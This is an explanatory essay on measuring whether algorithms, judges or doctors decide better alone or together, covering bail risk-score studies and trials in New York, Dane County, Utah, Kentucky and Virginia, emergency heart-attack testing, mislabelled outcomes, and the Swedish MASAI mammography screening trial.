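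Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss court. The strict judge releases 800, of whom 140 miss court. Researchers rank the lenient judge's 900 by the algorithm's predicted risk and pretend to jail the riskiest 100, which leaves 800 free. If 60 of those 100 missed court, then 120 of the remaining 800 did. The algorithm has matched the strict judge's release rate with 20 fewer people missing court. Researchers can observe all the outcomes used in this calculation because the lenient judge actually released all 900 people.

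Contraction tests the algorithm combined with the lenient judge, because the judge's 100 jailings stand and the algorithm only adds to them. If that judge is unusually good at spotting risks that aren't in the file, part of the improvement comes from the judge. Contraction also can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom the lenient judge had jailed, and it offers little to compare where all the judges release about the same share of defendants.

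### The New York bail study

Kleinberg and colleagues applied this idea to New York City, where judges made pretrial release decisions for 758,027 defendants arrested between November 2008 and November 2013. In the study's sample, judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. State law required judges to consider only that risk, so the algorithm predicts only that. The paper calls missed court dates "crime" for convenience, so its headline figures for "crime" refer to missed court dates.

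The algorithm used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small flowcharts, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Its inputs were the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. The researchers trained it on 443,751 cases and tested it on 110,938 others.

Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have recognized it and still thought jail too harsh. To help distinguish these explanations, the researchers sorted judges into five groups by leniency, comparing only judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week.

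The most lenient group of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next group jailed a further 6.6% of all defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. Starting from the most lenient group's releases, the algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only a further 2.8% of all defendants, or a 20.1% reduction by jailing a further 6.6%. All of the algorithm's extra jailings would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, compared with only a third of the stricter judges'. The stricter judges were therefore ranking defendants differently from the algorithm, with worse results, rather than applying a lower threshold to the same ranking.

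The better-known figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. The city could have 24.7% fewer missed court dates with the same number of people in jail, or jail 41.8% fewer people with no more missed dates. These figures are less secure than the contraction results because the simulation releases people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of released people with similar files. They report qualitatively similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about information that judges could see but the data lacked. In a separate set of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, where the outcome was either a missed date or a rearrest, the corresponding reductions were 18.8% and 24.5%.

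The researchers also trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges, using only the files. Releasing people in the order it ranked them worked much better than the judges' real decisions. The algorithm had no access to anything a judge saw in the courtroom, so if those observations had helped on the whole, the judges' decisions should have been better. Apparently those observations added more noise than information. At least for bail in New York, this counts against the argument that judges are useful because they know facts the system lacks. It leaves open whether they have useful facts in a minority of cases, and whether a judge given a good risk score would depart from it mainly in those cases.

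Judges may have aims besides preventing missed court dates, and Kleinberg and colleagues checked how their algorithm did on some of these. In their simulations, a suitable version of the algorithm also reduced the share of black and Hispanic people in jail, and every category of crime fell, including violent crime. But they couldn't check aims that nobody records, such as sparing a single parent a week in jail. They chose bail because the law gives judges an unusually narrow task there, and they say the same approach would be foolish for sentencing.

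The estimated gains also assume that the court jails and releases exactly the people the algorithm picks, so the simulation measures AI alone. Kleinberg and colleagues say that they aren't proposing this, and that judges given such a tool may not follow it. The judges in the comparison weren't deciding entirely alone either, since they received a recommendation based on a six-item checklist. The study is good evidence that New York's bail decisions could have been much better, but it can't show how much of that improvement would remain if judges made the final decision.

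### Randomising what the judge sees

To learn how judges decide with a recommendation, researchers have to show it to them. Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that if researchers show it in randomly chosen cases, they can measure how it changes the number of false positives and false negatives, even though the number of false positives remains unknown both with and without the recommendation.

Suppose a court randomises 2,000 cases, and treat cash bail as jail for simplicity:

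| | Released | Released and rearrested | Released, not rearrested | Jailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 cases without AI | 700 | 175 | 525 | 300 |
| 1,000 cases with AI | 650 | 150 | 500 | 350 |

The false negatives are the people released and rearrested. They fall from 175 to 150, or by 2.5 percentage points. The false positives are people in jail who would have stayed out of trouble, and nobody can count them. But each group also contains some total number, N, of people who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge either releases such a person, which is a true negative, or jails them, which is a false positive. So

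false positives + true negatives = N

Because a lottery formed the two groups, N is the same in both, apart from chance. There are N − 525 false positives without AI and N − 500 with AI, so N cancels when we subtract one from the other. There are 25 more false positives with AI, a rise of 2.5 points, even though the data are consistent with anything from 0 to 300 false positives without AI.

The general result, with FN for the share of false negatives, TN for the share of true negatives and ℓ for the cost of a false positive relative to a false negative, is

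L(human with AI) − L(human alone) = (change in FN) − ℓ × (change in TN)

In the example this is −2.5 + 2.5ℓ points. The AI makes no difference if the two errors are equally bad, helps if a false positive is half as bad as a false negative, and does harm if it is twice as bad. A court that looked only at rearrests would have judged the tool a success in all three cases.

The minus sign in front of ℓ is correct, although one line in the journal version of the paper (2025) implies a plus sign. That line has false positives and true negatives changing in the same direction, when they should change in opposite directions. This error would turn the 25 extra false positives into 25 fewer and make the AI look good at any ℓ. The theorem that follows the line has the correct sign, and so does the derivation in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

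The proof needs few assumptions, and a well-run trial satisfies most of them. The trial must randomize whether the judge sees the recommendation, and one case must not influence the next. The recommendation must also affect the defendant only through the judge's decision. This last assumption would fail if the judge read the score aloud and it frightened the defendant into behaving better. It could also fail because judges in Dane County can attach conditions to a signature bond, such as monitoring or drug tests, and the analysis ignores these conditions. If a high score leads a judge to add monitoring, the monitoring may prevent a crime even though the score didn't change the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail.

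The definition of a right decision also somewhat favors cash bail, because it counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would have committed a crime on a signature bond, even if that person pays, is released and commits the crime anyway. In the Dane County data used in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021), 29 of the 481 cases with cash bail still led to new violent criminal activity.

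### Why AI alone gets a range

The trick with N doesn't work for AI alone, because in no group did the AI decide. Researchers know what it recommended in every case, though, and can split the same 2,000 cases accordingly:

| | AI recommends release | AI recommends jail |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI: judge releases | 520 (110 rearrested) | 180 (65 rearrested) |
| Without AI: judge jails | 80 | 220 |
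| With AI: judge releases | 560 (125 rearrested) | 90 (25 rearrested) |
| With AI: judge jails | 40 | 310 |

In the group without AI, the judge and the AI make the same errors where they agree, so only their disagreements affect the comparison. In 180 of every 1,000 cases, the judge released someone whom the AI would have jailed. The outcomes of these cases are known, and the judge made 65 errors where the AI would have made 115. In another 80 cases, the judge jailed someone whom the AI would have released, and nobody knows what those people would have done. Overall, the AI alone would make 30 fewer errors than the judge if all 80 were harmless, and 130 more if all 80 were dangerous.

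The other group narrows this range. When judges saw the AI's advice, they released 560 of the 600 people it recommended releasing. Of those 560, 125 were rearrested and 435 were not, so between 125 and 165 of the 600 would be rearrested if all were released. The 600 in the group without AI should be similar, and 110 of them were rearrested, so between 15 and 55 of the 80 people in jail would have been rearrested if released. The AI alone therefore makes between 0 and 80 more errors than the judge.

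That range is enough to show that AI alone isn't better than the judge if both errors are equally bad, but not to establish complementarity. If a false positive is half as bad as a false negative, the judge with AI has a loss 12.5 per 1,000 cases lower than the judge alone. But the loss for AI alone could be anything from 12.5 below the judge with AI to 47.5 above. More cases wouldn't shrink this range, because it comes from the missing outcomes. It shrinks when judges agree more often with the AI's recommendations to release.

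The real ranges in Dane County were narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have set needless cash bail more often than the judge. The method also suits fast-moving technology, because researchers can use an old trial's records to score any algorithm they can run on the files, even one built after the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with Llama 3, a language model.

### Working from ordinary court records

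Many courts will never run an experiment, but researchers can still use their records to rule out some explanations for judges' decisions. The UChicago Crime Lab (2024) asks whether New York judges make systematic mistakes in predicting missed court dates. This is hard to tell because researchers don't know what a judge values or what else the judge has seen. A judge may be lenient with young defendants on purpose, or may know about a family problem that isn't in the file.

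An invented example shows how researchers can sometimes tell that a judge is jailing people who are less likely to miss court than others the judge releases. Lenient judges see 1,000 defendants aged 30 to 40 who are charged with theft and have never missed court. They release 950, of whom 95 miss court. If the other 50 would all have missed it too, the total would be 145, so that is the maximum for the group. A strict judge sees 1,000 similar defendants and releases 700, of whom 60 miss court. That leaves at most 85 of the 300 jailed defendants, or 28%, who would have missed court. Yet the same judge also releases defendants of the same age and on the same charge who have often missed court before, and half of them miss it again.

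Nothing the judge saw in the courtroom can justify that pattern as a way of preventing missed dates, because the calculation already allows for the possibility that everyone in jail would have missed court. A difference in values could explain it only if the judge wanted to go easier on people with a history of missing court, which is hard to believe. This argument requires random assignment of cases and some very lenient judges. Without them, the range of possible outcomes is usually too wide to rule anything out. For example, if a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 175 are rearrested, the rearrest rate if all 1,000 were released could be anywhere from 17.5% to 47.5%.

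*Sensitivity analysis* measures how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn a result, though it can't establish the result with certainty. Suppose an algorithm would jail 100 people whom judges released, 50 of whom missed court, and release 100 people whom judges jailed. Released people with files similar to those of the jailed group miss court 15% of the time. If the jailed group would miss court at the same rate, the swap prevents 35 missed dates. It prevents none if the jailed group was 3.3 times as risky as their files suggested. The reader can then decide whether judges are likely to have detected that much extra risk.

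*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* takes a cautious approach to designing new tools. The PSA always gives the same score to the same facts, so there are no records of similar people who received different scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues worked out a range of possible results for each alternative rule and changed the existing rule only if the change looked better in the worst case. When they gave new violent crime a low enough weight, they could safely flag fewer people as potentially violent. When they gave it a high weight, the method kept the PSA's existing rule. For the overall choice between bond and cash, the data were too noisy to support any change. This caution can leave a bad rule in place because there is too little evidence to replace it.

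### Whom to test for a heart attack

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, study this problem in medicine. Emergency doctors decide which patients to test for a heart attack, and results exist only for the patients they test. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict patients' risk and examined cases where doctors' decisions did not match the predicted risk.

The study found that doctors made errors in both directions. They tested many patients whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, and those patients got little benefit. They also left some high-risk patients untested, and these patients went on to suffer serious heart problems or die more often than they should have if the doctors had been right about them. Without this evidence, the decisions not to test could have reflected good judgement, since a doctor can see how much pain someone is in and an algorithm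 that reads records can't. The researchers could check because what happens to untested patients can be observed, unlike what jailed defendants would have done if released.

Later illness is still imperfect evidence. A doctor may leave a very frail patient untested because treatment would do more harm than the disease, so a heart attack the next week doesn't prove that the doctor misjudged the risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore also compared shifts that test more patients with shifts that test fewer. If patients don't choose their shift, this works much like comparing lenient and strict judges. The comparison confirmed the main findings.

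Because doctors test some patients too much and others too little, a hospital that only tells them to order fewer tests may lose some that would have saved lives. An algorithm might help the hospital move tests from the over-tested patients to the under-tested ones, although the study doesn't show that doctors would follow the algorithm's advice.

### When the recorded outcome isn't the one that matters

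All of these methods treat the recorded outcome as the one that matters. Often it is a *substitute outcome*, a quantity recorded in place of the one that matters. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives rearrest, the cost of care and diagnostic test results as examples. People usually reason about the outcome that matters, such as whether a patient is ill, while the algorithm predicts the recorded one. Scoring both against the recorded outcome therefore favours the algorithm.

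How much errors in the outcome records distort the comparison depends on the kind of error. If clerks enter 10% of outcomes wrongly at random, a human who is right 80% of the time will appear to be right 74% of the time, and an AI that is right 85% of the time will appear to be right 78% of the time. The gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 4, but the AI still scores higher.

The result can reverse if the AI and the records share an error. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 500 come from a heavily policed district and 500 from a lightly policed one. In each district, 200 defendants commit another crime. Police arrest 160 of them in the heavily policed district but only 40 in the other. The AI has learned from arrests, so it rates everyone in the first district as high-risk and everyone in the second as low-risk. The judge doesn't have this bias and correctly rates 60% of those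 who reoffend and 60% of those who don't in each district.

| | Right about crime | Right about rearrest |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 56% |
| AI alone | 50% | 62% |

The AI predicts crime no better than a coin toss, but when checked against the records, it is six percentage points more accurate than the judge. If the judge starts to copy it, the judge's measured accuracy will rise from 56% to 62% while their true accuracy falls from 60% to 50%. In a study, this would look like augmentation. Randomising the recommendation would not reveal the problem, nor would adding more defendants, because their outcome data would have the same flaw.

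Expert consensus raises a similar problem in medicine. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes using cases in which experts consistently make the same decision. This is sensible when the consistency comes from expertise, but the paper acknowledges that it isn't always clear whether consistent experts are correct. If most radiologists overlook a certain kind of faint tumour, a panel of them will label those images healthy. An AI trained on these labels will also overlook the tumours and be scored as correct, while a radiologist who spots one will be scored as wrong.

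Guerdan and colleagues point out that enrolling a patient in a treatment programme may raise the cost of care while improving the patient's health. If a hospital measures illness by cost, such a programme will appear to make patients sicker. Cost also understates the needs of people who are ill but struggle to get treatment, which is why the hospital tool that predicted spending disadvantaged black patients.

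Guerdan and colleagues found that only a small fraction of earlier experiments on human-AI decisions examined factors of this kind. The best protection is to judge decisions by an outcome that couldn't be distorted in the same way as the AI's training data. For a scan, that might be a biopsy instead of a panel's opinion, and for bail, missed court dates instead of rearrests. When no such outcome is available for everyone, researchers can collect one for a random sample of cases and check whether the AI still has an advantage. They can also compare results between heavily and lightly policed districts, because an advantage that appears in only one type of district may come from differences in policing.

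## Randomised and natural experiments with judges

In Dane County, Wisconsin, bail judges received a risk score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in about half of their cases. The score changed some of their decisions but had no detectable effect on crime, missed court dates or time in jail. The county had wanted a risk tool partly because of concern about race. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) mentions a 2017 petition claiming that black people were 48% of the county's prisoners but 5–6% of its residents. The county had Harvard's Access to Justice Lab test the PSA instead of simply adopting it.

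### How the PSA reaches a recommendation

The Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, paid for the research that produced the PSA in 2013. It wanted a tool that worked anywhere in the United States without an interview, which takes staff time and can raise legal problems. By January 2024, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah were using the PSA statewide, according to the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Dane County CJC Learns Results of Multi-Year Justice Study* (2024).

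The PSA assigns points for a person's age, current charge and record. For example, a 21-year-old might already have an open case and one misdemeanour conviction, and have missed one court date in the past two years. On the scale for new crime, this person gets two points for being under 23, three for the open case, one for the conviction and one for the missed date. The total of seven converts to a score of 5, where 6 is the highest risk. On the separate scale for missed court dates, age doesn't count and the same person scores 4. A third calculation determines whether the person is flagged for violence.

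These scores are forecasts that mean the same thing in every county. Each county writes its own Decision Making Framework, a set of rules that combines the scores with local law, policy and resources to produce recommended bail terms and a level of supervision. The rules also reflect how much risk local officials will accept, so two people with identical scores can receive different recommendations in different counties.

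### The Dane County trial

In the Dane County trial reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and staff printed the PSA report if the number was even. Only the clerk knew which numbers were coming, so prosecutors couldn't steer a case into either group. The report went to the commissioner, the judicial officer who holds first hearings, and also to the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of informing all three. For example, a defence lawyer who saw a low score may have argued harder for release.

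In both groups, the commissioner had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Lawyers sometimes added facts about the arrested person's job, family or record. The trial didn't cover everyone the police arrested, because people charged with misdemeanours could pay a standard amount and leave before any hearing.

Assignment ran from the middle of 2017 to the end of 2019, with two years of follow-up. The lab expected to finish in 2022, but its final report is from January 2024. Griffin and colleagues found modest, statistically significant shifts towards the PSA's recommendations. These are the decisions for people with a new-crime score of 5:

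| Decision | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond (no payment) | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

People with low scores tended to get easier terms, which roughly offset the shift towards harsher terms in the first year's data. Imai and colleagues count 705 signature bonds in each group, out of 943 cases without the PSA and 948 with it. An evaluator who looked only at the overall release rate would have concluded that commissioners ignored the tool.

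There was new crime in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The report also found no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues conclude that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, which is a little too strong, since a trial can miss a small effect. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (Jiang, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of the trial's precision, with counts for the first arrests of 4,445 people. New crime followed in 700 of 2,210 cases with the PSA (31.7%) and 653 of 2,235 without it (29.2%). A simple 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 5, so a large fall in crime is very unlikely, but a modest rise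 is still possible.

The PSA may have made decisions more consistent. In their interim report on the first year, Greiner and colleagues found that bail types and amounts varied less when commissioners had the PSA, an effect they describe as strong. Treating similar people alike has some value even if crime stays the same, but consistency doesn't help if the common standard is bad. One commissioner also handled most of the hearings, so the trial provides little evidence on whether the PSA makes different judges agree.

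### Why nothing else changed

Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is that the PSA sorted people poorly in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail before their case ended, those with high risk scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than those with low scores, and the pattern for new crime was similar.

That comparison may understate how well the scores work. If commissioners kept the riskiest high scorers in jail longer or supervised them more closely, those people had fewer chances to miss court or offend. The PSA has also done better elsewhere. In *Public safety assessment*, DeMichele et al. (2020) examined 164,597 Kentucky cases and found that the PSA predicted about as well as other accepted criminal justice tools, although the link between the score and missed court dates differed by race.

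The other explanation is that bail rarely affects how people behave. The lab estimates that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave on a signature bond but not under, for example, low cash bail. The rest would behave well under either or badly under either. If this is right, better bail decisions could have reduced crime only slightly. Among people with a score of 5, the PSA moved 13 in every 100 from signature bonds to cash bail. If bail changes the behaviour of 5% of those 13, the extra cash bail prevents misconduct by fewer than one person in 100, an effect the trial was unlikely to detect.

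The 5% figure is less secure than the trial's main results, because the lottery decided who got a PSA report, not who got cash bail. To estimate the effect of bail itself, researchers have to compare people who received different decisions, and the commissioner may have known things about them that aren't in the data. Still, the estimate raises an awkward possibility for anyone who wants a better risk score. A perfect forecast of who will miss court is of limited use if the judge's main remedy doesn't get them there. (Dane County also expanded text-message reminders of hearings around the time of the study, which may do more.)

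### The reanalysis and the case for the judge alone

Ben-Michael and colleagues used part of the same trial to compare all three ways of deciding. The 2025 version of their paper covers 1,891 first-arrest cases. They call the results an illustration of their method, based on interim data.

When the judge didn't see the PSA's recommendation, the judge's decision differed from it in slightly more than 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but didn't change the share of wrong decisions. On this evidence, the PSA produced no augmentation in Dane County, let alone complementarity.

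The PSA alone would not clearly have done better than the judge either. When the two disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher, and following it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail without clearly reducing the number of people who committed crimes after release. For non-white defendants, the PSA alone had a significantly higher overall error rate than the judge alone.

The preferred option still depends on ℓ, the weight given to needless cash bail relative to the other error. The judge alone is clearly better than the PSA alone if ℓ is 1.78 or more, that is, if needless cash bail is treated as nearly twice as bad. Below 1.78, the data don't show which is better, so the PSA alone could still be better for someone who cares far more about crime than about needless bail. However, the PSA alone wasn't clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

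Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for a rule for when to show the PSA to the judge. The best rule they found reserves it for people with fairly high scores on both scales and a violence flag. This would reduce the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it. A similar rule for when to follow the recommendation would gain 0.4 points in the worst case. The Dane County data show little sign of the different strengths that made deferral worthwhile in the thousand-case example.

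Llama 3, an open language model, was no improvement on the PSA. It too would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge. But the model received only the same few inputs as the PSA, not the police account of the arrest or anything the lawyers said, so the comparison is a poor guide to what a current model could do with the full file.

### A second trial, with harsher judges

The same lab has since tested the PSA in four Utah counties, where the judges differed from the tool in the opposite direction. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first-arrest cases. The judges decided from files, without a hearing, so no defendant or lawyer could address the judge. The lab randomised by person, so anyone arrested again stayed in the same group.

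Utah's judges were far harsher than the PSA. When they could not see its advice, 52.7% of all cases ended in cash bail even though the PSA would have recommended release. When they could see it, the figure was 46.1%. Among only the people the PSA would have released, judges required cash bail from about 80% without the advice and about 72% with it. Overall agreement with the PSA rose by about 6 points, close to the rise in Dane County.

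This suggests that the direction of the PSA's influence depends on how judges decide without it. In Dane County it encouraged more cash bail for people with high scores, while in Utah it mainly increased releases. Crime seems to have changed little in Utah as well. Judging from the published figures, police rearrested or cited about 16% of people in the group without the PSA and 17% in the group with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

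Many readers would call it a success if more people went free without paying and crime stayed about the same. Imai and colleagues show that this judgment depends on how much harm we attribute to cash bail itself. The more harm we attribute to it, the better the judge with the PSA looks compared with the judge alone, who imposes cash bail more often.

Imai and colleagues also criticise the kind of forecast the PSA makes. Suppose two people each have a 30% chance of committing a crime if released. Cash bail would stop one of them completely and make no difference to the other. Both would get the same risk score, although bail is useful for only one. Some people might do worse on cash bail, for example because they lost their job while in jail. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would estimate what happens under each possible decision, but they haven't built one for courts to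 use.

Estimating such effects requires assuming that researchers know everything relevant that influenced the judge. This assumption is more believable in Utah than in Dane County because the lab obtained the police accounts and the other materials that Utah judges saw. It could still fail if, say, a judge recognised a name from an earlier case.

### Statewide changes in Kentucky and Virginia

Researchers can cover more judges by studying a whole state's adoption of a tool, but they then have to separate the tool's effect from everything else that changed. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) used data on more than one million criminal cases to study a 2011 Kentucky law that made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. Kentucky was then using an earlier tool, not the PSA. Judges considerably changed how they set bail, but pretrial release rose only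 slightly, and missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. Over time, judges drifted back to their old habits.

That drift matters for interpreting trials, because a short study might have covered only the period when Kentucky's judges were most compliant. But Stevenson had no comparison group of similar judges who were not subject to the law, so other changes in policing, courts or the population of defendants could explain part of the pattern.

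Results from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, were more encouraging. The county adopted the PSA in 2014, and Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial Reform in Mecklenburg County Leads to Increased Pretrial Release* describes an evaluation of more than 60,000 people's cases by the research organisation MDRC. Courts used less money bail and released more people without payment, and neither missed court dates nor new crime rose. However, MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* evaluates the PSA together with related policy changes, and the county had already been using another risk tool. The study supports the reforms as a package, but it is hard to say how much the PSA contributed.

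Arnold Ventures announced favourable results for the PSA from Lucas County, Ohio, but has since added a notice that the results could not be reproduced and that a new analysis replaces them.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia's adoption of a sentencing tool that identifies low-risk people convicted of non-violent felonies for punishments other than prison. The tool led judges to give shorter sentences to people with low scores and longer sentences to people with high scores, but the study did not detect a gain in public safety or a fall in imprisonment.

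One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so the tool gives young people higher risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulations, following the tool strictly would have reduced imprisonment overall but made young people considerably more likely to go to prison relative to older people. Part of the benefit was therefore lost because judges applied a principle that many people share.

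### What judges' overrides reveal

In each of these places, judges often did not follow the tool. They may have information that the tool lacks, they may be pursuing some other legitimate aim, or they may be mistaken or biased.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It studies bail judges who could override an algorithm, and uses the near-random assignment of cases to judges to account for not observing what detained defendants would have done if released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

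Angelova and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the successful judges used relevant private information more and overreacted less to striking events. Their success supports the case for human-AI teams by showing that some judges working with an algorithm can achieve complementarity, but the average judge in the study didn't. To use this result, a court would have to identify from past decisions which judges override the algorithm well, and a judge with few overrides might look good by luck.

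The Utah trial gives some support to both private information and error. These are the shares of people rearrested or cited for a new crime within two years, in the group whose judges didn't see the PSA:

| | PSA would recommend release | PSA would not |
|---|---|---|
| Judge released without cash | 9.8% | 17.4% |
| Judge required cash bail | 14.0% | 23.1% |

Within each column, the people from whom judges demanded cash offended more often. This would be expected if judges were picking up real signs of risk, although those signs may have been in the PSA's detailed scores, which a yes-or-no recommendation leaves out. Where judges disagreed with the recommendation, however, the people they released had a 17.4% rate of new crime, while the much larger group from whom they demanded cash had a rate of 14.0%. This looks like poor ranking of risk, but it isn't proof, because some people in the cash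 group spent time in jail, where they could not commit crimes that would count, and jail may have made others more likely to offend.

Even overrides that increase crime aren't necessarily mistakes. The Virginia judges who spared young people seem to have had a different idea of what a sentence is for. This explanation is less persuasive for bail, where the law usually gives judges a narrower task. It also fits badly with the New York bail study, in which courtroom observations seemed to add more noise than information.

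Bias is the most troubling explanation. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) studies the same Kentucky reform as Stevenson. The law made release without money bail the default for people with low or moderate scores, but judges could override it if they gave a reason. Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also responded more to the reform, which would have widened the statewide racial gap even if each judge had treated black and white defendants alike. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for different regional trends.

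Recent figures from New York City show a similar gap. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) summarises a Data Collaborative for Justice study covering 2021 to 2023. The city's assessment recommended release without conditions 88% of the time, with little difference by race. Judges followed that advice in 51% of non-violent felony cases and 30% of violent ones. In the violent cases, they followed it for 43% of white people, 32% of Hispanic people and 26% of black people.

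The New York gap is weaker evidence of bias than Albright's comparison. "Violent felony" covers crimes that vary widely in seriousness, and the summary doesn't show whether the groups faced similar charges or had similar records. The low overall rate might also reflect judges' worries about danger in cases where the assessment mainly estimated whether the person would return to court.

A court that wants better overrides needs to know which explanation applies. Where judges are acting on private information, the court should let them override the tool, and perhaps record the information so that the tool can use it. Where they object to punishing youth, lawmakers should decide whether age belongs in the score. Requiring a reason for each override is not enough to remedy bias, since Kentucky's judges already had to give one. Courts would also have to check whether judges accept the same reason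 for black and white defendants.

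## Trials with real patients

Risk scores changed some judges' decisions without a detectable effect on crime. The results from breast screening are better. In the Swedish MASAI trial, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than those without it, and did 44% less mammogram reading. There is much less evidence from ordinary consultations, and a study of colonoscopy suggests that doctors may get worse at working without AI once they are used to it.

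### The Swedish screening trial

Screening programmes use double reading because a single radiologist overlooks some cancers. Even two readers miss some, and many countries are short of radiologists. Software could help by finding more cancers or saving radiologists' time, and the MASAI trial tested both.

In the AI group, only examinations with the top risk score of 10, about a tenth of the total, went to two radiologists. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were instructed to switch on the marks only at the end of their reading. They were also told to recall the riskiest 1% of women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In any difficult case, a radiologist could ask for a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

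These results are from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. The last row comes from the rates in the later report by Gommers and colleagues.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
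| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers that appeared after screening | about 82 | about 93 |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false alarms. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, the difference in cancer detection had fallen just short of statistical significance. Sánchez gives the interim rates as 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 per 1,000 in the control group.

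Finding more cancers doesn't always help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused trouble, and a woman who has one removed goes through treatment for nothing. Hernström and colleagues therefore examined the types of extra cancer found in the AI group. Most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had 23 more cancers that were still confined to where they began. About half of these were high-grade, and there was no increase in the low-grade kind most likely to be harmless. This is encouraging, although a tumour's appearance under the microscope can't show for certain what it would have done if left alone.

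Interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds, are a better test because they include the tumours that screening missed. Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and the result narrowly met that limit. So the trial is good evidence that a programme can cut its reading by almost half without missing many more cancers. It doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although some headlines claimed it did. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, also describes the fall as non-significant, though the panel is enthusiastic about the trial as a whole.

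Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the groups should have started with about the same number of tumours. Unless chance explains the difference, most of the extra cancers must have been ones that would otherwise have stayed hidden for the whole follow-up period. Some of those would have been found at the next screening, perhaps when they were harder to treat, and others might never have caused harm.

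Finding harmless tumours raises the trial's figures for sensitivity, which were 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, because sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If AI found dangerous cancers early, the next screening round should find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the group screened without AI.

MASAI compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it, but usually one radiologist read each image with the software and two read it without. Cancers found and false alarms are findings, and the number of readings is a process measure. Interval cancers come closest to a patient outcome, though they don't measure deaths directly. The trial can show augmentation of a screening programme but not complementarity, because the software didn't decide alone in either group. It also can't separate the benefit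 of the software's marks on the images from the benefit of having two people read the riskiest ones.

Spillover between the groups is also possible, because the same sixteen radiologists read for both. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

### What the software does alone

Researchers can estimate AI alone from old mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 of them from five British screening services. The software flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer, and the first radiologist to read the images flagged 43.7%. It correctly cleared 94.3% of the healthy women, against the radiologist's 95.2%. (Both sensitivities are far below MASAI's, at least partly because the researchers followed women for 39 months and so counted more late cancers as missed.)

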